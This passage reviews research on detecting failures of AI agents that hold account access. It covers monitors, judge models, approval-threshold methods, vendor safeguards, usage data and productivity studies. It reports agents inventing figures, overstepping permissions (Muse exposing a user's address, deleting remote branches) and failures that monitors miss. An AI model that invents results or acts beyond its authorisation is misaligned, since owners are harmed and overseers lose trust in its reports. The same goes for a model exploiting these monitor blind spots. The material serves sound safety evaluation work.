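These rules work because someone could write down beforehand what a correct run had to contain. That is possible for "Pay the printer's invoice" but not for "deal with my inbox". The rules also assume that the tools return accurate information. If a forged invoice contains a plausible account number and the agent copies it faithfully, every internal check passes. Dubey concludes that a monitor cannot detect a wrong but well-formed number from the run alone and needs an outside reference. For the printer's invoice, that could be the account number from the last payment.

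Broad rules tend to interrupt too much. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested safeguards for agents that operate a phone by tapping its screen. On 150 harmful tasks, a gate made of hand-written triggers had a needless-intervention rate of 46%, compared with 4% for a gate that consulted an AI model. The triggers worked poorly when screen layouts changed.

### Statistical monitors

A statistical monitor doesn't need a list of forbidden actions. It learns what successful runs look like and flags departures from them. Dubey's main monitor describes each step with 43 to 60 numbers, which cover the wording of the output, the tool, the delay and any error. It predicts the next step from the steps so far and measures how far the real one differs. It then keeps a running total of these surprises:

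Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ is how unusual step t is compared with healthy runs, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. If κ is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 3, steps that each score 1 will trigger it at the seventh. The total can therefore detect a drift in which no single step looks alarming, but a payment made at the fourth step would already have gone out. Every monitor of this type that Dubey tried still missed very slow changes of goal.

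The whole process takes less than a thousandth of a second per step. Dubey tested the approach on 2,823 runs, using three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and planted most of the failures deliberately. The results varied widely between sets of runs:

| Planted failure | Share caught, from the worst set of runs to the best |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself | 48% to 100% |
| Series of tool errors | 17% to 100% |
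| Sudden change of goal | 66% to 86% in four of five sets |
| Garbled tool result | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document returned | 0% to 20% |

Loops and repeated errors change how an agent behaves, but a wrong document may leave its behaviour looking normal. Dubey therefore added nine measurements of content, such as whether a result resembles the question and whether its format is valid. Detection of corrupted content rose from 0.28 to 0.59, and detection of behavioural failures improved slightly. The gain depended on the software, and there was no gain when the corruption left the text of the tool results unchanged.

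Failures that nobody planted are a harder test. Dubey found 11 in 30 runs, including three in which the agent had made up a count. The behavioural monitors caught one of those three. Even after Dubey refitted the monitor to runs with the same randomness setting, it raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. These results are a reason for caution, but they include too few natural failures to give a reliable estimate of how well the monitors work.

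Statistical monitors also transfer poorly between models. When Dubey fitted one to runs by a Qwen model and applied it to a Llama model doing the same tasks, its AUROC was 0.527, and it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Refitting it to the Llama model raised the AUROC to 0.885. Refitting takes seconds but requires healthy runs from the new model. A vendor that updates its agent every few weeks might have to collect new runs after each update.

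Many failures also end too quickly for the monitor to catch. In the 1,882 runs from other researchers, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of going wrong, and the monitor detected none of these failures. It caught about half of the failures that lasted nine steps or more, but these made up only 7% of the total. This fits the earlier finding in *Failure as a Process* that coding agents typically lock in a failure one step after the decisive error.

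A company that runs its own model can also monitor activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. Naagarajan and Streif recorded them in 660 simulated customer-service runs, of which only 64 succeeded. Scoring each run by how far its activations were from those of successful runs detected failures with an AUROC of 0.787. Counting steps alone gave 0.716, so much of the monitor's apparent skill may come from failed runs having a different length. For failures without any tool error, some of them taken from other runs, the monitor's AUROC was only 0.624, with a 95% interval of 0.523 to 0.720. Customers of a commercial agent usually can't read its activations, so this method is mainly for vendors.

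### A second model as judge

A judge is a separate AI model that reads the user's request, some of the history and the proposed action, and decides whether the action is acceptable. Unlike the statistical monitors, it can consider the meaning of a request. Each check requires an extra model call and usually adds a delay of seconds.

Early AI judges missed many failures. Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 161 distinct prompts. It caught 54.8% of failures (95% interval 44% to 65%) and raised false alarms on 5.2% of healthy cases. It caught all 21 sudden changes of goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted context. The statistical monitor caught all the corrupted-context cases.

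Dubey designed a system in which the cheap monitor decides when to call the judge. When the judge was assumed to catch 90% of failures, the system retained 82% of the detection that judging every step would provide. With the measured rates, it retained 43%. Both figures come from simulated records, but the drop illustrates how much a layered design depends on the quality of its last layer.

A judge can also lack the evidence it needs. Naagarajan and Streif asked a Mistral model whether each customer-service run had succeeded, and it called 99% of them failures. Its stated confidence also did not separate failures from successes (AUROC 0.433). Success depended on the final state of a database, but the judge read a conversation that could end in the same polite hand-off whether the run had succeeded or failed. Similarly, an agent could report that an invoice is paid whether or not the payment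 went through.

Newer models detect failures much better when they have detailed instructions and check actions one at a time. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) uses simulated phone apps whose internal records show which tap caused a violation. It pairs each of 210 unsafe runs with a harmless run in which the agent performs the same operation with the user's authorisation, so a judge that blocks all payments would score badly.

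| Judge | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless runs blocked at least once | Median delay per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.4% | 7.6% | 5.1 seconds |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.0% | 8.1% | 25.4 seconds |
| MobileGrail, a small model for phones | 20.3% | 15.7% | 4.7 seconds in a compressed version |
| OS-Sentinel, an earlier safeguard using Kimi-K2.6 | 60.7% | 57.1% | — |

Gemini missed 3.4% of unauthorised actions, which is among the best results for any detector. Its instructions included rules for each app and many worked examples, which a vendor could not easily write for every website. It also added about five seconds to each action, or more than three minutes to a task of forty actions. A detector that runs in the cloud also receives every screen, including bank balances and private messages. Zhang and colleagues built MobileGrail to keep that information on the phone, but it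 misses more unauthorised actions and raises more false alarms.

OS-Sentinel used Kimi but did far worse than Kimi alone. Zhang and colleagues explain that OS-Sentinel reacts more to signs of risk, such as opening a sensitive app, than to actual violations. An agent has to open the banking app even to pay a bill correctly.

Judging an action often requires evidence from much earlier in the task. In one example, the agent reads the right recipient's number at step 2, selects the wrong recipient at step 6 and confirms the transfer at step 9. A detector has grounds to intervene from step 6, and its last chance is step 9. MobileGrail therefore keeps running notes on what the user has authorised. Zhang and colleagues tested it with and without those notes on 35 pairs of identical actions, one authorised and one not. It judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs with the notes and in 7 without them.

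Zhang and colleagues also used MobileGrail to guard a working agent during 110 tasks. Attacks that fully succeeded fell from 13 to 3. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because an attack the guard interrupts counts as partial. The agent completed 58 tasks, up from 48, because it received an explanation whenever the guard blocked it and could try another way.

### When the right answer is to ask

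Many actions are neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. For example, only the owner knows whether a transfer to a new supplier is wanted. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small judge model to choose between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. They collected 9,203 recorded steps, most from agents working in nine real business applications, including a password manager, an accounting system and an email server.

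On the main test, Safety Sentry asked first in 5.1% of the cases where it should have executed the action, and executed the action in 5.0% of the cases where it should have asked. Claude Opus 4.7, working from instructions without special training, had rates of 13.5% and 14.8% for the same two errors. Safety Sentry refused 92.7% of the actions it should have refused.

Two AI models wrote the test's answers, and the researchers then audited those answers and reported 92% human agreement. An error rate of 5% is therefore smaller than the remaining 8% disagreement about the right answers. More than 60% of the test actions called for a question or a refusal, a far higher share than an owner would see in a normal week.

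The email server is the most relevant case for personal accounts, because Safety Sentry's training data excluded it. On that server, Safety Sentry asked unnecessarily before 16.5% of harmless actions and executed 7.7% of the actions it should have asked about first. If an agent took 1,000 actions a month and nearly all were harmless, the owner would receive about 165 needless prompts, compared with about 50 at the rate for familiar applications.

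The right decision can also depend on the user's preferences. Chen and colleagues added short notes about these preferences that changed the correct answer for an otherwise identical action. With the notes, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.5%, while Safety Sentry's fell only from 88.4% to 87.0%. The notes stated the relevant preference explicitly, but few users write down their preferences that clearly.

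Safety Sentry took 1.57 seconds to check a step, and the agent took 3.75 seconds per step. An older guard, Llama Guard 3, took 0.15 seconds but output only "safe" or "unsafe", with no reason or question for the user.

### Setting the threshold to a risk budget

Someone has to choose the threshold for any detector that produces a score. Safety Sentry refuses an action whenever refusal is its most likely answer. Otherwise it compares the probabilities it gives to executing and asking:

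q = probability of executing / (probability of executing + probability of asking)

It executes the action if q reaches the threshold and otherwise asks. The thresholds that gave the lowest combined error were 0.78 for the password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a support-ticket system. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold for their main results using the test data, which normally makes a detector look more accurate than it is, but a threshold chosen on separate data gave similar results.

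Feng and colleagues start from the amount of harm the owner will accept. Their system, CORA, uses a method called conformal risk control. An AI model scores the risk of each proposed tap. The researchers then take n past actions, label each as harmful or harmless, and choose the highest threshold that satisfies:

(number of harmful actions scoring at or below the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

CORA executes actions whose risk scores are at or below a threshold. With 999 labelled actions and a risk budget of 1%, that threshold can let through at most nine harmful ones. If future actions resemble the labelled ones, at most 1% of them are expected to be both harmful and executed. This holds even if the risk scores are poor, because poor scores lead to a lower threshold and more interruptions. CORA sends the actions it doesn't execute to a second model, which prompts the agent to reconsider, stops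 it or refers the decision to the user.

The budget is a share of all proposed actions, so even a small budget can allow every harmful action when failures are rare. In the earlier worked example, 0.1% of an agent's actions were harmful. About one in 999 labelled actions would be harmful, and a budget of 1% would let CORA execute everything. Stopping nine out of ten harmful actions would require a budget of 0.01%. The formula cannot meet that budget with fewer than 9,999 labelled actions, because the extra 1 in the numerator would exceed it even if none of those actions were harmful.

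The bound is also an average that counts every harmful action equally, whether it costs $5 or $20,000. It assumes that future actions will come from the same mix as the labelled ones, but attackers have a strong incentive to produce actions unlike those. Feng and colleagues propose giving more weight to labelled actions from the apps a user opens. This would help when the mix of apps changes, but not with a new kind of attack.

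CORA's results depended heavily on the test. Its rate of needless interventions was 0.42% on 150 ordinary phone tasks and 19.2% on the 150 harmful tasks. On MobileRisk, a public test by other researchers, it caught 76.5% of unsafe cases but wrongly flagged 53.9% of safe ones.

CORA also didn't lower the measured harm rate on the harmful tasks, which was 4.4% with CORA and 3.6% for the same base agent alone. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent can keep its harm rate low by doing very little, so they put more weight on whether the system handled each task correctly. On that measure, CORA scored 79.8% and the base agent 44.4%.

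### Stopping a failure and explaining it afterwards

Only a check that finishes before an action takes effect can prevent irreversible harm. MobileGrail, Safety Sentry and CORA examine an action while the agent waits. Naagarajan and Streif's detector gives one score to a whole run, so it is useful only for review afterwards.

Explaining a failure is harder than noticing it. On Who&When, a well-known collection of failed runs by groups of agents, early methods correctly identified the step that caused the failure in 25.5% of cases in one part and 8.8% in the other. Later work has reported higher scores, but Naagarajan and Streif show that some of these scores mean little, because in their own runs a rule that always named the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time.

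The rule of always naming the last step did so well because most of those agents had given up, and the researchers had labelled giving up as the decisive step. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) contained an action after which the goal was out of reach. On failures with a confirmed decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. These failures also most resemble a wrong payment, since the owner can usually still finish the job after an agent gives up.

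A diagnosis can still be useful if it arrives before anything leaves the system. When a run failed a fixed rule, Dubey returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts, told it which check had failed and let it continue. This rescued 45% of the failed runs, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again. Overall task success rose from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run. Giving the agent details of the error, often including the correct total, rescued only 36%.

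Retrying did not help when the tool itself was broken, because the tool returned the same bad result. The method also depends on being able to undo earlier steps. Software can restore an agent's record to an earlier step, but this does not return money the agent has already sent.

### Checks in Codex, Dots and Muse

Some companies already use a second model to approve actions. OpenAI added Auto-review to its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, an area where it can read files, edit some of them and run commands. With Auto-review, a separate agent reviews any action that would go beyond the sandbox.

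*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 went to an automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer method after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, a person would have received 720 prompts.

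These numbers measure how rarely the check interrupts people, not how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have stopped. Trębacz and colleagues write that the reviewer performed well on tests with dangerous actions and catches "many of the actions humans would want stopped", but "many" could mean a miss rate of 5% or 40%. A review at the edge of the sandbox also does nothing about damage inside it, such as the agent deleting project files it has permission to edit.

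OpenAI also applies Auto-review to its own always-on agents, along with sandboxing and activity monitoring. For its consumer product, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists rules that owners can write themselves and a separate check before a Dot acts.

Meta's agent, Muse, has two layers of monitoring. The first is a set of models and classifiers that checks the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injections and other threats. These run outside the part of the virtual machine where the agent works. The second, Sentinel, monitors outgoing actions. Axios reports that it can allow an action, block it or send it to the user, and Sheasha writes that the agent cannot override it.

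Sentinel is well placed to prevent irreversible harm because it acts before a message or payment leaves the machine. But the sale of Robb's keyboard suggests that acting early does not help if it checks only for permission. Judging each message against what Robb actually wanted would have required something closer to the notes in MobileGrail.

An owner comparing Dots and Muse would want to know how often each check misses a failure or raises a false alarm, but these figures are hard to find. Sheasha writes that Meta expects its safety systems to make mistakes "much less frequent", which is a prediction rather than a measured rate. OpenAI tested Dots as a whole against malicious emails, so the results do not show how much its separate check contributed.

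Meta offers outsiders up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Such rewards help uncover weaknesses, but they do not measure how often attacks succeed, because people report the attacks that worked, not how many they tried. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in a leading laboratory's monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced that four outside organisations would evaluate its safeguards and monitoring systems from within the company.

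### Which failures detectors catch

The most encouraging results come from narrow tasks or from tests in which researchers supplied the detector with the relevant rules:

| Failure | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stops without finishing | 7 of 7 caught, with no false alarms | Dubey; natural failures in 30 runs; a rule that looks for an empty or unfinished last step |
| Agent invents a figure | 26 of 26 caught | Dubey; failures provoked on purpose; a total that software could recalculate |
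| Agent uses more permissions than it should | 51% caught | Dubey; a statistical monitor on another group's recorded runs |
| Agent gives inaccurate information | 4% caught | Same monitor and runs |
| Agent takes an unauthorised action in a phone app | 96.6% blocked | Zhang and colleagues; simulated apps; Gemini 3.8 Flash with detailed rules |
| Agent should ask before acting in an unfamiliar email system | 92.3% held back | Chen and colleagues; a real email server with invented contents |
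| Tool returns a plausible but wrong number | Not detectable from the run alone | Dubey; needs an outside record |

Nearly all of these results come from simulated services, planted failures or short tasks, and researchers have not shown the same rates in ordinary customers' accounts. No single detector covers all the listed failures. A sensible design would set fixed rules for amounts and payees, use a lightweight monitor to catch loops and errors, and have a judge check any action that is hard to undo against a record of the owner's instructions before it goes through. Combining detectors would catch more failures, but each would add its own false alarms.

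The earlier worked example assumed an agent worth $100 a month that takes 1,000 actions, one of them harmful, with a cost of $0.50 for each false alarm. At Safety Sentry's rates for familiar applications, false alarms would cost about $25 a month, and the agent would break even if a missed failure cost about $1,500. At its rates for the unfamiliar email system, false alarms would cost about $82, and the break-even loss would fall to about $230, mostly because of the extra false alarms. The calculation assumes that the owner reads all 165 prompts and answers each one correctly.

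## What usage records and surveys show

An owner who gets 165 needless approval prompts a month can read them all, approve them unread or turn them off. Usage records, mostly from coding agents, show which option people choose. Surveys cover how much access firms say they give agents and how closely they say they monitor them.

### How often agents do something irreversible

The most detailed records come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other firms use to build products on its Claude models. A Claude model then judged whether anyone could undo each action, whether a person was involved, and how risky the action was.

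Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way.

If 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, an agent that takes 40 actions per task would do something irreversible about once in every three tasks. At 1,000 actions a month, it would do so about eight times. An agent that handles email and bills would probably have a higher share of irreversible actions, because nearly half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, so one that edits files a hundred times counts a hundred times as much as one that sends a single email.

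The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgements, Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved, but it sometimes wrongly said someone was. So at least a quarter of the calls probably had no human involvement. The average also doesn't show whether people oversaw the irreversible actions. Calls without a person outnumber irreversible ones by more than thirty to one, so people might have overseen every irreversible action or none of them. Human involvement was also lower on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%).

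Claude's risk scores are even rougher. Claude gave an average risk score of 2.2 out of 10 to agents that traded cryptocurrency on their own. Anthropic uses the scores only to compare actions, and it could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated. It also could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed an agent's work afterwards. The data end in early 2026, months before Dots and Muse reached the public.

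### From approving actions to interrupting them

People who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them or switch them off, which is called approval fatigue. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can choose to have all actions approved automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

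Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between a request and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that people gradually stop approving each step and instead actively monitor the agent, intervening when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. They are averages for users with similar experience, so the people who interrupt may not be the ones who approve everything automatically. Experienced users may also take on harder work that needs more correction. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. Most often (32%), the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't measure how many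 harmful actions people stopped in time.

The most experienced users are also unusual, so part of the rise from 20% to 40% may reflect who kept using the product. Everyone in the analysis of automatic approval had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Someone who lost important files in the first week and quit would not be among them.

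Interrupting an agent also requires someone to be watching. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the cut-off for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, before falling somewhat. Few people will watch a screen for that long. People can also test software before they release it, which Anthropic says makes it unusually easy to supervise, but they can't test an email after an agent has sent it.

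On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches 35% of the time and asked for approval or confirmation before acting 11% of the time.

A high approval rate is compatible with careful reading. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, an owner who catches every harmful action approves 99.9% of prompts, close to the 100% approved by an owner who reads none. To measure attention, a company would have to mix known bad requests in with the ordinary ones and count how many of them people refuse. The figures on automatic approval show how often people let an agent act without asking, but they are weak evidence of how carefully people read the prompts that remain.

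Even people who read an approval prompt may miss a mistake. In a case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development) in a software project. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. A hurried person who saw that command would probably have thought it matched the request.

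Anthropic now offers an automatic check in place of prompts. The check missed 17% of overeager actions in the company's own tests, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic also argues against rules requiring people to approve every action, saying they would create friction without necessarily improving safety. Its data are consistent with that view, but Anthropic also sells an agent that is more convenient with fewer prompts.

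### The rise from 27% to 65%

In July 2026, Srikumar and Nguyen wrote that the share of "action" tools, which agents use to edit files, run code or make financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The original study, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), measured tool downloads, not how agents used the tools, so these figures don't show that two-thirds of what agents do changes something in the world.

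Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers add them by installing an MCP server, a small program that usually offers several tools for one service. An AI model sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent. Human experts agreed with about 80% of its choices.

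Download counts were available for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. Stein treated each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a server for controlling a web browser has 20 tools that click and type and five that read. One installation then counts as 20 uses of action tools and five of reading tools, even if the agent only reads.

"Action" is also a broad category that includes both editing a file on a developer's own computer and sending money. Software and IT servers accounted for 90% of server downloads. The 65% is compatible with Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, because people can usually undo an edit to a file. The download counts leave out many of the ready-made connections that consumers use inside chatbots, and Stein warns that the counts may mostly reflect tools that developers are trying out.

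The trend still matters for account access because most of the increase came from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. A tool that can only look up train times is easy to assess, but one that controls a browser can also submit a payment or delete an account. Among tools published by registered companies, action tools' share of downloads rose even further, from 21% to 71%.

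The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This 34-fold increase was close to the 36-fold growth in public tools of all kinds over the same period. Some of the published payment tools may never have moved any money.

### Records that detectors need

Observability means having enough records to work out what an agent did. These records include logs, which list events, and traces, which link the steps of one task in order. In *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI finds that current frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, do not consistently produce the records firms need to monitor those agents.

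If a log records only "payment tool used, no error", even the best detector relying on that log will find no sign that the money went to the wrong account. *Agent System Operations* (2026) states more generally that existing logs and traces are often too unreliable, incomplete or uninformative for anyone to detect unusual behaviour thoroughly, let alone find its cause.

*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) documents gaps in monitoring on Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents. Developers have to request the log repeatedly, and it covers only a recent period, so the relevant entry might be gone by the time a supplier complains about a missing payment. Developers also cannot search older entries, follow a task through its steps or receive an alert when an agent does something unexpected.

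Agent frameworks also keep records in different formats, and a detector written for one format may not work with another. *AI Agent Observability*, from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for software records, describes work on a shared format. The standard should cover frameworks including CrewAI, AutoGen, LangGraph and two IBM products.

According to Kovrr's *OTel Report 2026* (2026), well-designed technical records can show which tools an agent used, with what inputs and in what order, and can help reveal an abnormal run. But even good records can omit who authorised a sensitive action, because traces designed to find slow software were not meant to show this. Without that information, a detector cannot tell an authorised payment from an identical unauthorised one.

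Recording everything an agent does can be impractical. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example of a bank whose agents check new customers' identities and credit histories, storing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be too expensive, and several companies would each hold part of the record. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend choosing which details to log and monitoring high-stakes agents most heavily. They note that network security teams coped with a similar problem by recording perhaps one packet of data in 1,000. Sampling at that rate can reveal a general trend but would almost certainly miss a single mistaken transfer.

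Keeping more records may also not help the people an agent harms. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes a trace, which records an event, from accountability evidence, which connects the event to the responsible person and to a procedure that can change the outcome. Usman drove to a stranger's home after Muse arranged a sale. Even a perfect trace would have helped him little if it was stored where he could not see it.

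### What firms report

Surveys give very different impressions of how closely firms watch their agents, largely because they count different things. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers a survey by VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, and *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers another.

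Vendors ran the other surveys. *everyone bought ai observability nobody owns agent behavior* cites one by LangChain, which sells tools for building and monitoring agents. *52% of your enterprise AI agents are running without a security log*, by t49qnsx7qt-kpanks, discusses one by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. The third set of results comes from Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software.

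| Survey | Respondents | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, August 2026 | Organisations that deploy autonomous agents | Those that let agents make some production changes on automated checks alone, or are preparing to within a year | 56%, down from 75% in July |
| Survey reported by Pogorelec, October 2026 | IT professionals | Those who cannot measure the quality of their agents' output | 56% |
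| LangChain | More than 1,300 practitioners | Teams with agents in production that have "some form of observability" | 94% |
| Gravitee, 2026 | Large US and UK firms | Average share of a firm's agents that it actively monitors or secures | 47.1% |
| Dynatrace | Firms working on agents | Those that use observability when putting agents into regular operation | 57% |

LangChain's figure of 94% and Gravitee's of 47.1% can both be right. A firm that monitors 47 of its 100 agents has some observability, so it would count as a yes in LangChain's survey and as 47% in Gravitee's. The title of the post about Gravitee goes further than the survey, because "monitored or secured" does not mean "has a security log". An agent may have a log that nobody watches, or tight permissions and no log.

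In VentureBeat's surveys, the share of firms that let agents make changes without review, or plan to, fell from 75% to 56% in a month. This suggests growing caution, but the two groups of respondents may have differed. If only 50 people had answered each time, chance would produce a gap that large about once in twenty. The 56% also includes firms that don't yet allow unreviewed changes, and a firm that lets an agent update a website without review may not let it pay suppliers.

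A firm with monitoring software may still be unable to recognise a failure. In LangChain's survey, 32% of respondents said quality was stopping them from releasing agents, despite widespread monitoring. Pogorelec reports that 62% of IT professionals use agents to diagnose outages, while 56% cannot measure the quality of agents' output. If both figures describe the same group, at least 18% use agents to diagnose outages but cannot measure the quality of the output.

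### Stated caution and actual use

Firms that describe themselves as cautious may still leave the riskiest actions unchecked. Stein cites an earlier survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in use. Of those with agents in use, 68% limited how many steps an agent could take before a person stepped in, typically to ten or fewer. This limit does little to stop a wrong payment, because an agent can make one in fewer than ten steps.

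Consumers' attitudes are harder to compare with their behaviour because, as Stein notes, surveys often fail to distinguish agents from other uses of language models. Someone who says they trust AI with their email might mean that they let a chatbot improve a reply, or that they let an agent send messages unsupervised. A useful survey would have separate questions about reading, sending and spending, and would specify an amount of money.

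Meta says more than a quarter of Muse's users shopped through it, which shows considerable willingness to use agents for shopping, at least among people who had signed up. But company records like this leave out people who considered an agent and decided against it. They also don't distinguish permissions that users understood from those they didn't. Matt Robb, for example, chose "Allow Always" without expecting Muse to give strangers his address.

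Outsiders have few ways to fill these gaps. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which catalogues prominent agents and what their developers disclose, found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries.

Surveys of failures are also limited because firms can report only what they notice. In the SailPoint survey, 80% of companies using agents had seen unexpected behaviour, but the other 20% were not necessarily safer. Suppose agents make ten serious mistakes a year at each of two firms. The firm with good records finds eight and reports a problem, while the firm with no records finds none and truthfully reports none.

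## What productivity studies show

The main argument against waiting is that agents are already too useful to postpone. Withholding write access would lose only the benefits that depend on it, so readers of a productivity study need to know whether its AI system only read information, drafted work for approval, or acted on its own.

### Office work with reading and drafting

The best evidence on email comes from a randomised trial of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, reported in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). Half of the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into their email, documents and meetings. Copilot summarised email threads, flagged messages that needed an answer and drafted replies, but the workers still sent the messages.

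Over six months, the workers offered Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, which had averaged 11.7 hours a week before the trial. The 1.3-hour figure includes people who rarely opened the tool. For workers who used it in at least half of the weeks, the researchers estimated that it saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. Workers may have finished documents in 5% to 25% less time, and their meeting time did not change.

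A 2026 revision of the paper gives a lower figure for users, probably because it counts more occasional users. According to Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, the 80% of workers who used Copilot in the second half of the trial saved about two hours a week, or 17%. The saving for everyone offered the tool was almost unchanged, at about 1.4 hours.

Three of the 2025 version's four authors work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but the random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss. It is less clear what the workers did with the time, because the researchers found no clear change in how many tasks they completed. The researchers also cite Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that chatbots had no measurable effect on Danish workers' earnings or hours.

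TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* reports that a British government evaluation of Copilot found no evidence of productivity gains, although 72% of users were satisfied and staff reported saving time on drafting and summarising. Satisfaction and time saved on single tasks are therefore weak evidence that an organisation gets more done.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Teams with an agent made 50% more ads per worker than all-human teams and wrote better text, but the all-human teams made better images. The agents needed access to a shared workspace, not to anyone's email or financial accounts.

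Researchers at MIT and Stanford surveyed 277 accountants and analysed transactions from 79 small and medium-sized companies, as reported by CFO Brew (2025). Accountants who used AI closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner and handled 55% more clients a week. But they did not have significantly more unique clients, so they may have worked on the same clients' books more often. Accountants who adopt AI may also differ in other ways from those who don't. Data entry and month-end closing require access to financial records and sometimes permission to change a ledger, but not permission to make payments.

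### Code that waits for approval

Some of the largest measured gains are in programming. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. The company counted pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues can review before adding them to the main code. The average developer opened 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

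AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months, and linked AI use to a rise of about 1.46 times. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, and the data cannot show how much of it came from AI. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

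The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence about hidden defects, because developers reverse only the mistakes they find. Developers also made about 1.4 times as many reversals each, because they made more pull requests overall.

Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the volume also grew, roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review as before.

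A coding agent that opens a pull request is drafting for approval, because the main code stays the same until someone accepts the change. Late in the study, the company began to let automated reviewers approve some changes without a person. Developers can also usually reverse a code change, so these results are a poor guide to payments.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) investigated how much of the extra code became finished software. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier. Commits, the small recorded changes that make up a program, rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers added agents that work alongside them, and 180% once they added agents that complete a job unattended. The number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. In four app marketplaces, people's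 total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise.

The difference between the 140% and 180% increases in commits is a rough measure of what autonomy adds in coding. It means developers made about 17% more commits than they would have with supervised agents, or 2.8 for every 2.4. Most of the increase therefore came from tools that a developer can watch. A person still had to review the changes that unattended agents produced.

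Demirer and colleagues attribute the small rise in releases to human bottlenecks. Faster coding adds little output if people still review and launch the software at their old speed. The same would apply to household accounts. Suppose a person spends ten hours a month on bills, six preparing payments and four checking and approving them. An agent that prepared every payment instantly would let the person handle at most 2.5 times as many bills in the same ten hours. To handle more, the person would have to check less. That further gain is the best productivity argument for letting agents act alone, but undetected failures also do the most harm when people check less.

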